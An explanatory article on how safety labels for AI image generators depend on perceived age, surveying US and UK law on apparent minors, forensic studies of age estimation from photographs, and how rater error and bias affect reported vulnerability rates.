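# Uncertain ground truth in safety labels that depend on perceived age and other perceived attributes

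## What a safety label about age records

Some safety tests of AI systems depend on how old a person in an image looks. The law or a developer's policy may bar an image generator (software that makes pictures from written requests) from producing certain kinds of pictures of anyone under 18. To find out how often the generator breaks such a rule, evaluators collect its outputs, and a person (a rater) or software (an automated labeller) decides whether the figure in each picture is a minor. Evaluators then treat that label as ground truth, the machine-learning term for the reference answer against which they score everything else.

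Age is one of several perceived attributes, which a rater assigns by looking rather than from a record or the person's own statement. Race, gender and skin tone can also be assigned this way. The reference answer for all of these attributes is uncertain, so every figure that evaluators compute from it is uncertain too. Age is the most instructive case because real people have a date of birth, which researchers can compare with a rater's guess.

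Suppose a photorealistic generated image shows a young woman at a party holding a glass of wine. She could be seventeen or twenty-two, and one rater labels her "minor" while another labels her "adult". *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) points out that some platforms prohibit content that shows minors drinking, so the label matters. If she were a real person, her passport would settle the question. Because she doesn't exist, it is not obvious what would make either label correct.

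### Recorded age, apparent age and the category

The word "minor" can refer to any of three standards. Recorded age is a real person's age when the photograph was taken, calculated from their date of birth, and it is the same no matter who views the image. Apparent age is how old a person or figure looks to those who judge the image, so it can change with softer lighting or a different group of raters. The legal or policy category is defined by a cutoff that a legislature or company sets for one of these ages, usually with further conditions.

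The legal cut-off for a minor can change. In 1984 the US Congress raised it from sixteen to eighteen in a federal definition, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* (Title 18, section 2256). A photograph of a seventeen-year-old changed category that year, even though her actual and apparent age in it stayed the same. A label of "minor" therefore means little unless the evaluator states which age it refers to and where the cut-off lies.

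Whether an age label can be right or wrong depends on where the picture came from. For a photograph of an identified person, a document can establish the age. In the US, 18 U.S.C. § 2257 requires producers of sexually explicit material to examine an identity document for every performer and record the date of birth. Police work more often involves real people whom nobody has identified. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) describes how, in many of the cases that reach forensic analysts, the people in the images remain unknown and the analyst has to estimate their age. Each person still has a true age, so the estimate may be wrong, and a later identification could show that it was.

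A wholly synthetic person has no date of birth, so two raters who disagree about the age of the woman at the party cannot settle it by finding out more. But if somebody made the picture by altering a photograph of a real child, that child still has a recorded age, and the US definition of an "identifiable minor" accordingly includes a person whose image as a minor was used to make the picture.

A label on a synthetic figure can still be wrong. A rater may overlook a child in the background, press the wrong key, or call a figure an adult when almost everybody else would say it looks ten. The ground truth is uncertain only in boundary cases, where the subject could reasonably be placed on either side of a cut-off such as 18. A real person in such an image has an actual age, even if the rater doesn't know it, whereas for a synthetic figure there may be only raters' differing opinions.

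### The legal tests

The statutes that address apparent age most precisely concern sexual imagery, and only their wording on age matters here. American and British law treat apparent age differently, and the American law changed after a court ruled against it.

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the US prohibition from images made with real children to any visual depiction that "is, or appears to be" of a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held this wording overbroad and unconstitutional. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the provision applied regardless of how an image was made. Read literally, it covered a Renaissance painting, and a film with an all-adult cast if a jury believed that one of the actors appeared to be under age. The Court had earlier upheld a ban on real material, in *New York v. Ferber*, because making and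 circulating it harms the child who appears in it. It had also suggested in *Ferber* that film-makers could lawfully use "a person over the statutory age who perhaps looked younger", so Congress could not rely on that decision to justify making this alternative a crime.

The government argued that a defence in the Act solved the problem, since distributors could escape conviction by proving that the performers were all adults. The Court found the defence incomplete. It did not cover people charged with possession. It also did not cover makers of computer-generated images, even if they could show that no child had taken part, because it depended on the performers' ages and these images had no performers.

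Justice O'Connor distinguished between two kinds of image covered by the phrase "appears to be": images of adults who look like children and images made entirely on a computer. She agreed with the majority about the adults but would have upheld the ban on computer-made images. For that reason, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Supreme Court strikes down portions virtual child porn law*, counted the ruling on young-looking adults as 7–2. Most of the justices therefore gave a real adult's recorded age more weight than her appearance, but they divided over computer-made images.

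Congress rewrote the provision in 2003, replacing "appears to be" with wording that covers a digital, computer or computer-generated image that "is, or is indistinguishable from, that of a minor". An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it depicts an actual minor, and drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings fall outside the test. The viewer must now conclude both that the figure is under 18 and that the figure is real. Someone who recognises a picture as computer-made, but thinks the girl in it looks fifteen, would judge that it met the 1996 wording but not the 2003 wording. A rater who answers only "does this person look under 18?" hasn't recorded whether the figure seems real, which the statute also requires.

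The 2003 text is less clear about a digital photograph of a real adult who looks sixteen. The branch of the definition about using a minor in production plainly does not apply to her. The "indistinguishable" branch contains no express exception for her, although the defences are in another section, and the 2002 ruling was firmest on this kind of image. It is probably safest to read American law as treating her date of birth as decisive, though this is not explicit in the definition alone.

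British law gives appearance a far greater role. Under section 7 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, a pseudo-photograph (an image made by computer graphics or any other means that appears to be a photograph) counts as showing a child if that is the impression it conveys. This holds even if some of the physical characteristics are an adult's, provided that the predominant impression is of a child. The rule covers only pseudo-photographs, so a genuine photograph of a real adult is subject to the ordinary definition of a child as a person under 18. Section 65 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* applies a nearly identical test to other images, such as drawings, and explicitly includes imaginary persons and imaginary children. Under this test, an image can count as showing a child even if some characteristics "are not those of a child", which is broad enough to cover a cartoon figure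 with nonhuman features.

A newer British offence applies the approach to real adults. It covers realistic pornographic images in which a reasonable person would think that someone is under 16 or pretending to be, according to the human-rights memorandum accompanying the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The viewer must also think that the people are real, a requirement that a sufficiently realistic generated picture would seem to meet too. The offence does not cover fanciful pretence, and the government did not intend it to cover a performer who is clearly an adult and whose only marker of childhood is a costume. Recorded age matters again in a defence for people who took part in the act themselves, which requires, among other things, that neither participant was in fact under 16. According to the law firm JD Spicer Zeb, the offence came into force in England and Wales on 6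 November 2026.

| Rule | Young-looking real adult | Wholly synthetic figure |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1996: "appears to be" a minor | Inside the category if she looked under 18; struck down in 2002 | Inside if it looked under 18; struck down in 2002 |
| US, 2003: "indistinguishable" (U.S. Code) | Probably outside, because of recorded age | Inside if an ordinary viewer would take it for an actual minor; drawings outside |
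| UK, *Protection of Children Act 1978* | Outside, if the photograph is genuine | Inside if it looks like a photograph and the predominant impression is of a child |
| UK, *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* | No express exception | Inside if the predominant impression is of a child, drawings included |
| UK, 2026 offence (Home Office) | Inside if she seems to be under 16 or pretending to be | Inside if it also passes for a real person |

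The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making or possessing a thing made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, and "thing" includes a program. Parliament defined those images by reference to the 1978 and 2009 Acts, so the impression tests extend to image generators as well as single pictures. The provision was not in force when the Act became law in April 2026. Once it is, whether a program falls within the offence may depend on the impression its outputs convey.

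### Proxy for a fact, or the target itself

These statutes reflect, usually implicitly, two views of what the label means. In the first, apparent age matters only as evidence of recorded age, while in the second it is itself the thing to be measured.

The case for treating apparent age as a proxy for actual age begins with the reasoning in *Ferber*. If a rule is meant to protect the child in front of the camera, the deciding question is whether there was such a child, and appearance is evidence of that. This position also makes error easy to define, since labelling a real twenty-year-old "minor" is a mistake that her date of birth corrects. Researchers can compute a mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between estimated and recorded age, and can say that one rater is better than another. All of this still holds when the person is unidentified, because that person still has an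 actual age.

The proxy view, which treats apparent age as evidence of actual age, fails for the woman at the party because she is a generated figure. She has no actual age, so the gap between her estimated and recorded age is undefined. A defender of the view could instead ask what share of real people who look like her are under 18. If evaluators found 100 real women with closely matching faces and 40 of them were under 18, the label "minor" would have a 40% chance of being right about a woman of that appearance. But that share depends on where the evaluators looked. Matching faces from school photographs would yield a much higher share than matching faces from office badges, and a generated figure comes from neither place. Someone would have to choose a population before calculating the share, and the picture gives no basis for that choice.

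Kireev and colleagues took the other position when they built a set of 10,000 web images for testing software that detects children. They told annotators to judge from the image alone and not to look up facts about the person, because many jurisdictions include apparent age in their legal definitions and because one approach could then cover photographs, cartoons and statues. Harm is also an argument for labeling by apparent age. Congress found in 1996 that sexual images that appear to show children do damage through their content, however they are produced. The Supreme Court held that this finding did not justify a criminal ban on speech, but the First Amendment restrains the government, so a company can still act on the argument in its own product policy.

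Labeling by apparent age creates two problems. A real woman of twenty-two who looks sixteen is correctly labeled "minor" by this standard, even though she is an adult. If a platform removes her pictures because of the label, she has a fair complaint, even if every viewer surveyed thought she looked sixteen. The second problem is harder to see. If most viewers judge the children of some group to be older than they are, checking the labels against dates of birth would reveal the bias, but checking them against apparent age would not, because the viewers' shared opinion is the standard.

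Apparent age is also a matter of degree. If six viewers in ten take the woman at the party for a minor, the accurate description of her apparent age is that split. A researcher can keep it as a soft label, which stores a probability or a spread of ratings instead of a single category. A plain "minor" label discards the other four opinions. Kireev and colleagues met this problem on a small scale. Two annotators labelled every image and discussed their differences, but they could not agree on 63 images, which the researchers left out when they tested detectors. They report a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.98 and conclude that the task is well defined. That is about what 63 remaining disagreements in 10,000 would give, so the figure seems to describe agreement after discussion rather than first impressions. Random web pictures also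 probably contain few boundary cases. A set of images generated from requests for young adults would contain many more, so there is little reason to expect the same level of agreement.

Neither position works for every image. For a wholly synthetic figure, a label can be definitely right or wrong only under the target view. For a real person whose date of birth is available, ignoring that date in a measurement is hard to defend, although the 2026 British offence shows that a legislature may choose to ignore it in a criminal law. An evaluator who tests raters on photographs of real people and then has them label generated images has changed the standard partway through, and needs to justify applying the accuracy measured on the photographs to the generated images.

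### Whose perception, and whose intention

If a label records apparent age, somebody's perception has to define it. US law refers to an ordinary person viewing the image, and the 2026 British offence refers to a reasonable person. The 1978 and 2009 Acts refer only to the impression the image conveys, without specifying a viewer. In a contested trial, a jury or another finder of fact stands in for the imagined viewer and decides how old the person appears.

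Under the proxy view, experts deserve priority only if they come closer to recorded age, and the evidence that they do is poor. Cattaneo and colleagues (2009) showed medical experts and lay people photographs of physically mature adult women and asked whether each was under 18. According to the summary in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021), both groups did badly and the experts did no better than the lay people. In the 2021 paper's own study, five police analysts who do this work daily estimated ages across 100 images. Their agreement was moderate to good, but even five specialists from one unit did not supply a single apparent age per image.

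Under the target view, expertise may even be a handicap. A forensic doctor who knows that some trait is common in women of twenty-five will discount it, whereas an ordinary viewer will not, and the statute makes the ordinary viewer's conclusion decisive. The natural way to measure that conclusion is to ask many ordinary people, but the law has no rule for turning a panel's answers into one person's conclusion. If 55% of a panel take the figure for a minor, it is not clear whether "an ordinary person" would. A dataset label also differs from a verdict. The annotators for Kireev and colleagues chose "child" whenever they thought it more likely than not, which is a much lower bar than proof in a criminal court. How datasets and companies word such rules affects the label a good deal.

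Consulting the request may not remove the need to judge how old someone looks, even if the user who asked for the picture of the party specified a woman of twenty-five. American and British law treat such surrounding information differently. The 1996 US Act had a second provision, on material promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor. The Supreme Court struck that down as well, because the outcome depended on how someone had presented the material and not on what it depicted; a film could fall under the ban because of its title and trailers. Under the 2026 British offence, the reasonable person does take account of accompanying sound and information, which can change the judgement of the image but not replace it. Only what the defendant held or published with the image counts, however, and a claim to be a child has no effect if it is fanciful.

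The case against relying on the request is even stronger for measurement, because a written age does not change the picture or what a later viewer will conclude from it. Text and image also often differ. When Kireev and colleagues gave a language model only the captions of their images, it found 45.9% of those that showed a child, partly because many captions never mentioned one. Web captions are not requests to a generator, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to substitute text for looking at the image. It is sensible to keep two labels. One records what the user asked for, including any stated age, and is used to test whether the system accepts requests it should refuse. The other records what the picture shows, which a stated age of twenty-five cannot settle.

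### Measuring label errors

Once an evaluator has chosen a standard, four quantities describe how well a set of labels meets it. Suppose a rater labels 100 photographs of real people whose dates of birth are on file.

| | Recorded age under 18 | Recorded age 18 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "minor" | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Labelled "adult" | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the true share of cases in the set, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the rater labels as cases, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the rater labels as cases, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of items labeled "minor" that are true cases, here 16 of 24, or about 67%.

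Precision depends on the base rate even when the rater's error rates stay the same. The best detector that Kireev and colleagues tested combined a caption-reading language model with commercial software that estimates age from faces. It had a sensitivity of 75.3% and a false positive rate of 8.2%. Children appeared in 16.9% of the images on which the annotators agreed, and at that base rate about 65% of the detector's "child" labels were right. In a collection where one image in fifty showed a child, the same error rates would give a precision of about 16%.

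All of these numbers also depend on the standard used to score the labels. In the invented example, a large panel of ordinary viewers might look at the same 100 photographs and agree with the dates of birth in all but seven cases, taking five of the eight wrongly labelled adults for minors and two of the four missed seventeen-year-olds for adults. Scoring against apparent age then gives 23 true cases, of which the rater found 21. With the rater's labels unchanged, sensitivity rises from 80% to 91%, the false positive rate falls from 10% to 4%, and precision rises from 67% to 88%. Wholly synthetic images can only be scored against apparent age, which gives the rater better scores whenever rater and panel share the same misperceptions.

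Errors in judging age can then enter published results. A rater looks at the woman at the party and thinks "about seventeen, perhaps twenty". The form offers only "minor" and "adult", so the rater chooses one out of habit or by following a tie-break rule, an instruction that says which label a boundary case receives. Evaluators count the labels and report a vulnerability rate, the share of test attempts or outputs in which they judge the system to have produced prohibited content. That rate doesn't show the rater's uncertainty. Developers may use similar labels to filter children's images out of a generator's training data, or to train the next automated labeller, which then learns the raters' errors too. Evaluators can't always recheck the images, because the law restricts who may keep some of them.

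## How accurately people judge age from images

Most of the evidence on how well people judge age from photographs comes from forensic science, because courts needed such estimates long before image generators existed. Researchers have shown photographs of real people to doctors, police staff and members of the public, and compared their estimates with the recorded ages. An evaluator can learn from these studies how often a careful rater misjudges whether a real person is under 18. That error rate depends most on how close the person is to 18.

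### What examiners look at

Forensic examiners judge age from facial proportions, signs of sexual maturation and general physical development. These change a great deal during childhood but slowly or not at all after puberty, which makes it hard to judge whether someone past puberty has reached the legal threshold of 18.

A young child has large eyes relative to the face, a small nose and a rounded jaw. Faghel-Soubeyrand, Kloess and colleagues (2021) note in *Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces* that facial growth is fastest between birth and age five. According to Ferguson and Wilkinson (2017), in *Juvenile Age Estimation from Facial Images*, a girl's face is reaching its adult form by about eleven or twelve, while a boy's still has the growth spurt of puberty ahead. An examiner therefore has little facial growth to help distinguish a girl of sixteen from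 a woman of twenty.

Measuring a face instead of judging it by eye gives limited help in estimating age. Cattaneo, Obertovà and colleagues, in *Can facial proportions taken from images be of use for ageing*, used ratios between facial distances to sort photographs into four age groups, and 60.3% were placed correctly. As Ferguson and Wilkinson point out, the groups contained only people aged exactly 6, 10, 14 and 18. Sorting them is much easier than placing someone who could be any age. Ferguson and Wilkinson also describe a later project that found seven facial ratios with a correlation to age of 0.7 or more. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in age, so estimates for individual faces remain very uncertain.

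Signs of sexual maturation appear in a fairly regular order but at very different ages. *Use of Tanner stages to estimate chronological age* (Oliván-Gonzalvo, Sánchez-Quiroz and de la Parte-Serna, 2021), a review, lists genetics, nutrition, illness and living conditions among the causes, and notes that puberty now starts earlier than it did fifty years ago. The signs stop changing once a person is fully mature, so they do little to distinguish a girl who reaches that point at fifteen from a woman of twenty-five. The absence of these signs is more informative, and one of the papers in the review concludes that a child with no sign of puberty is reliably under twelve.

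Height and build have a similar weakness as signs of age, since a small adult and a tall 14-year-old can be the same size, and a photograph often contains nothing that shows scale. Kloess and colleagues interviewed the five police analysts in their 2021 study about such cases. The analysts used "borderline" for people of roughly 16 to 20, and one remarked that a 20-year-old can look 16 and a 16-year-old can look 25.

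Age is also harder to judge when less of the person is visible or the image is unclear. Liman, Kayhan and Yıldırım (2025), in *Evaluation of Images Marked as Child Abuse by Digital Systems*, reviewed a Turkish forensic medicine office's reports on 349 photographs and videos from 67 court cases between 2015 and 2022. Where most of the body was visible and the picture was clear enough, the experts gave an age range for 233 of 329 items (70.8%). Where the view was partial, distant or blurred, they gave one for 4 of 20 (20%), though this second figure is based on very few items.

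Nobody knew the true ages in these cases, so the percentages show how often experts felt able to decide, not how often they were right. The experts recorded "unknown" for 112 of the 349 items, almost a third. A labelling form that offered only "minor" and "adult" would have forced the experts to choose one of those labels for each of these items. They also judged the person to be over 18 in 125 items, although automated screening had marked all 349 as involving children.

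### Tanner stages in court

The best-known scale of sexual maturation divides puberty into five stages, named after the British paediatrician James Tanner. It lets a doctor who knows a child's age tell whether the child is developing early or late. Much of its early evidence came from a narrow group. For *Variations in pattern of pubertal changes in girls* (1969), Marshall and Tanner followed 192 white British girls in a children's home. The girls were photographed every three months, and one observer assigned all the stages.

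In American prosecutions, doctors reversed this reasoning by assigning a stage to the person in a photograph and telling the court how old that person probably was. Reuters Health reported that prosecutors in many of these cases had no way to confirm the ages of the people shown, which helps explain the demand for such testimony.

Tanner himself objected to the practice in a 1998 letter to *Pediatrics*, *Misuse of Tanner Puberty Stages to Estimate Chronologic Age*, written with Arlan Rosenbloom, a children's hormone specialist who had served as an expert in several federal cases. They called it "a wholly illegitimate use of Tanner staging". They wrote that no equation gives age from stage, and that even if one existed, mistakes in assigning the stage would produce large errors in the age. Doctors normally assign the stage at a physical examination, so using photographs makes those mistakes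 more likely, though nobody knows by how much. Rosenbloom and Tanner asked physicians to stop giving this testimony.

One objection to estimating age from stage of puberty is that knowing a typical girl reaches a stage at thirteen does not tell an examiner how old a particular girl at that stage is. To estimate her age, the examiner would need to know how many people of each age in her population are at that stage. The last stage has no upper age limit, since adults remain in it.

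A doctor named Kutz replied that the law may require only that a person *appears* to be a minor, and that the stage of development is a reasonable part of judging appearance. Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues, who summarise the exchange, note that Kutz still urged great care from the third stage onwards. The reply has some merit where a statute depends on appearance, but the doctors had been making a different claim in court, about how old the person actually was.

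Rosenbloom went on to test the practice on photographs of women known to be adults, in two studies that Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues review. In the first, he and his co-authors had four specialists in puberty assign a stage of development to 547 women from magazine photographs. A single examiner could have placed 26.5% of the women in the fourth stage, which is short of full maturity, and so estimated that they were under 18. All four apparently agreed on that stage for only 3.1%. In the second study, 16 specialists each judged ten women, and 69% of the 160 estimates put the woman under 18. The ten pictures were chosen to be a hard test, from websites that promoted a youthful look, so the 69% is not an error rate for adult women in general.

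Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues reviewed seven studies and concluded that the Tanner stages of puberty are useless for estimating age from stage 3 up. They also concluded that stages 1 and 2 may support a statement that someone is under 18, but not one about their exact age.

### Experts and lay people

Doctors might be expected to judge the whole picture better than other people do. Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009), in *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, who found that they did not, used photographs of 11 women from legal adult websites. Their raters were 25 medical specialists and 26 lay people in Italy and Germany. All of the women were adults, so every answer of "under 18" was a mistake. Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues give the share of such answers in each group:

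| Raters | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic pathologists | 31% | 49% |
| Paediatricians | 73% | 95% |
| Gynaecologists | 69% | 91% |
| Lay people | 50% | 76% |

Weighted by group size, the specialists' combined error rate was about 58% in Italy and 71% in Germany, compared with 50% and 76% for lay people. The claim that experts did no better is based on these figures. But the specialist groups differed widely. Forensic pathologists made fewer mistakes than lay people in both countries, while paediatricians made the most.

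The pathologists' better results are weak evidence that they judge age more accurately, because none of the photographs showed minors. The study therefore measured only the false positive rate, and a rater who answered "adult" every time would have had a perfect score. The pathologists may have been better at telling 17-year-olds from 22-year-olds, or they may just have been readier to answer "adult", in which case they would also have missed more real minors. The groups were also tiny, with two gynaecologists and three paediatricians in Germany.

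*The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases* (2014), by Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues, reports more favourable results for a sample that included both minors and adults. The study used frontal photographs of the faces of 50 females aged 10 to 19 from Germany, Italy and Lithuania. The experts had a mean absolute error of 1.63 years. Ferguson and Wilkinson report the lay figure from the same study as 1.84 years, about two and a half months higher, and software did slightly better than either group. Ratnayake and colleagues concluded that the face gives reasonably accurate age estimates up to 18, and they proposed using it for preliminary screening alongside other methods.

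Ferguson and Wilkinson then asked whether everyday contact with children affects how accurately people judge age. In an online survey, 504 people judged 30 photographs of white European children aged 0 to 16. For 20 of the faces, participants gave an age in years. They were exactly right 16.5% of the time and within a year 42.8% of the time, and their errors ranged from 8 years too low to 14 years too high. For the other 10, they chose among four age bands, such as 6 to 10 or 11 to 15, and picked the right one 65.5% of the time.

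The 41 participants who worked with children, most of them teachers, answered 33% of all questions correctly, compared with 35% for those who did not. Having children at home made no difference either, even when they were the same age as the child in the photograph. These results are evidence against the common assumption that parents and teachers are better raters. The survey provides little evidence about judgments around age 18, because only one of the 30 faces was in the oldest age band.

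### Errors in young children and near the cut-off

The clearest comparison between younger and older children comes from *The Dartmouth Database of Children’s Faces* (Dalrymple, Gomez and Duchaine, 2013), a set of photographs that psychologists built for other purposes. It shows 80 white children aged 6 to 16, wearing black hats and gowns to hide their hair and clothing. At least 20 adults, mostly students, estimated each child's age after seeing example faces aged 5, 10 and 15. The average estimate for a child differed from the recorded age by 1.36 years.

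Dalrymple and colleagues list each child's recorded age and average estimated age. The two differ by an average of about 0.8 years for the 11 children aged six or seven, and about 1.7 years for the 17 aged twelve to sixteen. The raters underestimated the ages of 13 of those 17. The average estimate was 11.7 for one fifteen-year-old girl, and 14.2 and 12.7 for the two sixteen-year-olds, both girls. The hats and gowns may account for some of this, since hairstyle and dress help distinguish a teenager from a child. The results suggest larger errors near 18 but do not measure them, because few of the children were in their mid-teens and none was over sixteen.

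Another comparison, *Human Versus Computer* (Polastro, 2019), does include people over 18. It drew on a survey in which people estimated the ages of 47 individuals, from newborns to 25-year-olds, in ordinary clothed photographs. Polastro divided ages into three groups (under 14, 14 to 18, and over 18) and counted an answer as wrong if it put someone in the wrong group. Respondents placed about a third of the adults in the younger groups, and the error rate was highest for people aged 14 to 18. That peak is partly due to the grouping, because a 15-year-old can be placed in a group that is too young or too old, whereas an adult can only be placed in one that is too young. But the result for adults agrees with the studies of adult women, and it came from photographs that nobody had chosen for a youthful look.

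An error of a year and a half sounds small, and for many purposes it is. Whether it matters for a label depends on the distance to the cut-off. Suppose that a rater's estimates scatter around the recorded age in a bell curve, with no lean towards older or younger. The standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is then about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, which makes it about 2.0 years for the experts in the 2014 study and 2.3 years for the lay people. If the spread is the same at every age, it follows how often each group would take a minor for an adult:

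| Recorded age | Experts (mean error 1.63 years) | Lay people (mean error 1.84 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 3% | 4% |
| 16 | 16% | 19% |
| 17 | 31% | 33% |
| 17½ | 40% | 41% |

These figures are calculated from an assumed bell curve rather than observed, and real raters probably make more large errors than the curve predicts. The pattern still holds that a rater who almost never mistakes a twelve-year-old for an adult will mistake nearly a third of people who have just turned seventeen for adults. Experts have almost no advantage over lay people at that age, where an evaluator would most want one.

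The same rater can therefore look excellent or poor depending on the ages in the test set. The expert in this calculation mislabels about 8% of people if recorded ages are spread evenly from 8 to 28, but about 32% if they are spread evenly from 16 to 20. Images generated from requests for young adults are closer to the narrower set, so accuracy measured on photographs with a broad range of ages will overstate how accurately those images are labeled.

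Mean absolute error also doesn't show whether guesses tend to be too high or too low, which affects how often minors are mistaken for adults and adults for minors. If the expert's guesses were not skewed either way, the expert would call about 31% of seventeen-year-olds adults and the same share of nineteen-year-olds minors. If the expert guessed a year too young on average, with the same spread, the expert would call only about 16% of seventeen-year-olds adults, but half of nineteen-year-olds minors. The results for the Dartmouth teenagers and Polastro's adults both suggest a tendency to guess too young. The faces in these studies were mostly white and often female, so it is unclear whether this tendency is the same for every group of people.

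### One rater and the average of many

The Dartmouth figure of 1.36 years and the 2014 figure of 1.63 years were calculated differently. Dalrymple and colleagues averaged the guesses for each child and then measured how far that average was from the child's true age, while Ratnayake and colleagues calculated an error for each examiner. The two image sets also covered different ages, so the gap between the figures doesn't show how much averaging reduces error.

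Averaging age estimates from many raters reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. One rater may guess low in general, and another may have a niece who looks like the girl in the picture. These errors tend to cancel. But if the girl looks older or younger than she is, the raters will share an error that stays in the average, however many of them there are.

Most of the error in the Dartmouth averages was shared across raters. Dalrymple and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between faces with the disagreement among raters and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 for the averaged estimates. Given how widely the estimates varied from child to child, a typical value of 0.97 implies that chance differences among raters moved a child's average by less than half a year. The averages were off by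 1.36 years, so adding more raters would have made them more consistent but hardly more accurate.

These high correlations also illustrate why agreement does not prove accuracy. More than 20 people rated the fifteen-year-old girl, and their average of 11.7 was more than three years too low. Someone who had only the ratings would have seen strong agreement and no sign of the error, which can be detected only with a date of birth. If the label is supposed to record apparent age, as it must for a wholly synthetic figure, 11.7 is a good measurement because it reflects how old she looked to those raters.

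### Agreement among people who work with police material

Researchers who use real police files usually have no recorded ages to compare with, so they can only measure how closely the estimates agree. In one small study that Oliván-Gonzalvo and colleagues describe, three paediatricians estimated the ages of 44 young people in confiscated photographs. All three gave the same age in 20% of cases and came within two years of one another in 76%. These figures don't limit how far the estimates could be from the true ages, because all three paediatricians could have made the same error.

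In the 2021 study by Kloess and colleagues, 99 of the 100 files had complete data. For those files, the intraclass correlation among the five analysts was 0.63 when measuring whether they agreed on the actual age and 0.73 when measuring only whether they put the images in a similar order. By the usual benchmarks, the first is "poor to moderate" and the second "moderate to good". The first is lower because some analysts consistently guessed higher than others. On the same files, one analyst's estimates averaged 4.1 years and another's averaged 7.7.

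The stricter figure is the relevant one for a label with a cut-off. Two analysts may put every image in the same order by age, but if one always guesses three years higher, they will disagree about everyone whose two estimates fall on either side of 18.

Even without a date of birth, disagreement between estimates can set a lower limit on error. The highest and lowest estimates for the same file were typically four to five years apart. When two estimates of a person's age differ by four years, at least one must be wrong by two years or more. None of the analysts' estimates in this set was above 16, so most of the disagreement was about children well below the cut-off. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same five people agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.91) when they sorted the files into the legal categories of severity.

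The interviews also showed that a police label may not record the analyst's best guess. One analyst explained that, from about fifteen upwards, believing the person is a child is not enough, because a jury would have to be confident of it too. An analyst who works this way will leave some probable minors unlabelled. An evaluator who uses police labels as ground truth therefore adopts a cautious standard of proof along with the age estimates.

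A 2017 study by Kloess and colleagues shows how a high percentage of agreement can mislead. Four police employees and one researcher coded images from a closed case, and each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common. The pairs gave the same answer for 87% to 95% of images, but kappa ranged from only 0.39 to 0.73. Most of the images were plainly not illegal, so they were easy to agree on. Of the images that at least one coder in a pair flagged, both flagged only 30% to 60%.

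The coders' label combined two questions, whether the image showed a child and whether it was indecent, so these figures do not measure disagreement about age alone. The combined label is still closer than a pure age estimate to what many safety evaluations use, because an evaluator who judges whether an output breaks a rule about minors usually gives a single answer covering both age and content. If prohibited outputs are rare, two raters can agree on 95% of a batch and still differ on half of the images that determine the vulnerability rate.

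### Whether training helps

Teaching people where to look might improve their estimates, even if contact with children does not. Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues studied which parts of a face people use when they correctly tell a child from an adult. Sixteen people, nine of them police analysts, each completed 2,400 trials. On each trial, they saw a face rebuilt from a random selection of its visual details and decided whether it was a child's or an adult's. The researchers compared correct and incorrect answers across about 38,000 trials to work out which details had helped.

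The bridge of the nose and the eyebrows helped people recognise adults, while the eyes, the lower nose and the jawline helped them recognise children. This fits how faces grow and partly matches what police analysts had said they look for. Participants also differed in skill. The computer adjusted the amount of detail to keep everyone at about 75% correct, so skill was measured by how much detail a person needed. The weakest participant needed nearly three times as much as the best, which leaves room for improvement, at least in principle.

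Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues propose training analysts to attend to these features, citing earlier work in which directing people's attention to a useful part of the face improved their judgments of its sex. They did not test such training for age, and their experiment used only 12 faces, all white. Telling children from adults is also easier than telling a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old. A rounded jaw that identifies a young child may not help distinguish two people whose faces have both stopped growing.

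Training with feedback, in which raters see the recorded age after each guess, has a better chance of correcting personal habits such as guessing three years too high. Police analysts seldom get that feedback because many of the people in their files are never identified, which may be one reason the five analysts' estimates differed so much despite years of practice. A set of ordinary photographs with known dates of birth would be an easy way to provide it. Such practice could reduce disagreement among raters and remove any average bias, but some error would remain because some women of twenty-two look seventeen to everyone, including people trained to judge age.

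## How errors vary with the person shown and the person judging

Averaging over many raters reduces the errors that differ between raters but not the bias they share, as the Dartmouth ratings illustrated. When the person shown is close to 18, that shared bias can determine the label.

Suppose a boy has just turned 17, and raters' guesses scatter around his true age with a standard deviation of two years. A single rater has about a 31% chance of guessing 18 or over. If 25 people judge him independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.4 years, and the chance that it reaches 18 is below 1%. Now suppose the boy looks two years older than he is to every rater. A single rater wrongly calls him an adult 69% of the time, and averaging 25 raters' guesses raises that error rate to more than 99%.

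Mean absolute error doesn't reveal bias. In *How old was he?*, Thorley (2021) gives the example of two guesses, one ten years too low and the other eight years too high. Their mean absolute error is nine years, but their bias is only one year.

### The other faces in the batch

A rater's guess about one face depends partly on the other faces in the set. *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* (Clifford, Watson and White, 2018) analysed guesses from 81 people, who each judged 384 faces. The study used 3,968 Australian passport photographs, with 31 males and 31 females at every age from 7 to 70. Some faces were fully visible, and others had grey patches over a third or a half of the image.

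The root mean square error was 8.4 years for clear faces and 10.8 years for half-covered ones. This measure gives large misses extra weight, and the faces ran up to age 70, so these errors are not comparable with the errors of one or two years in the studies of children.

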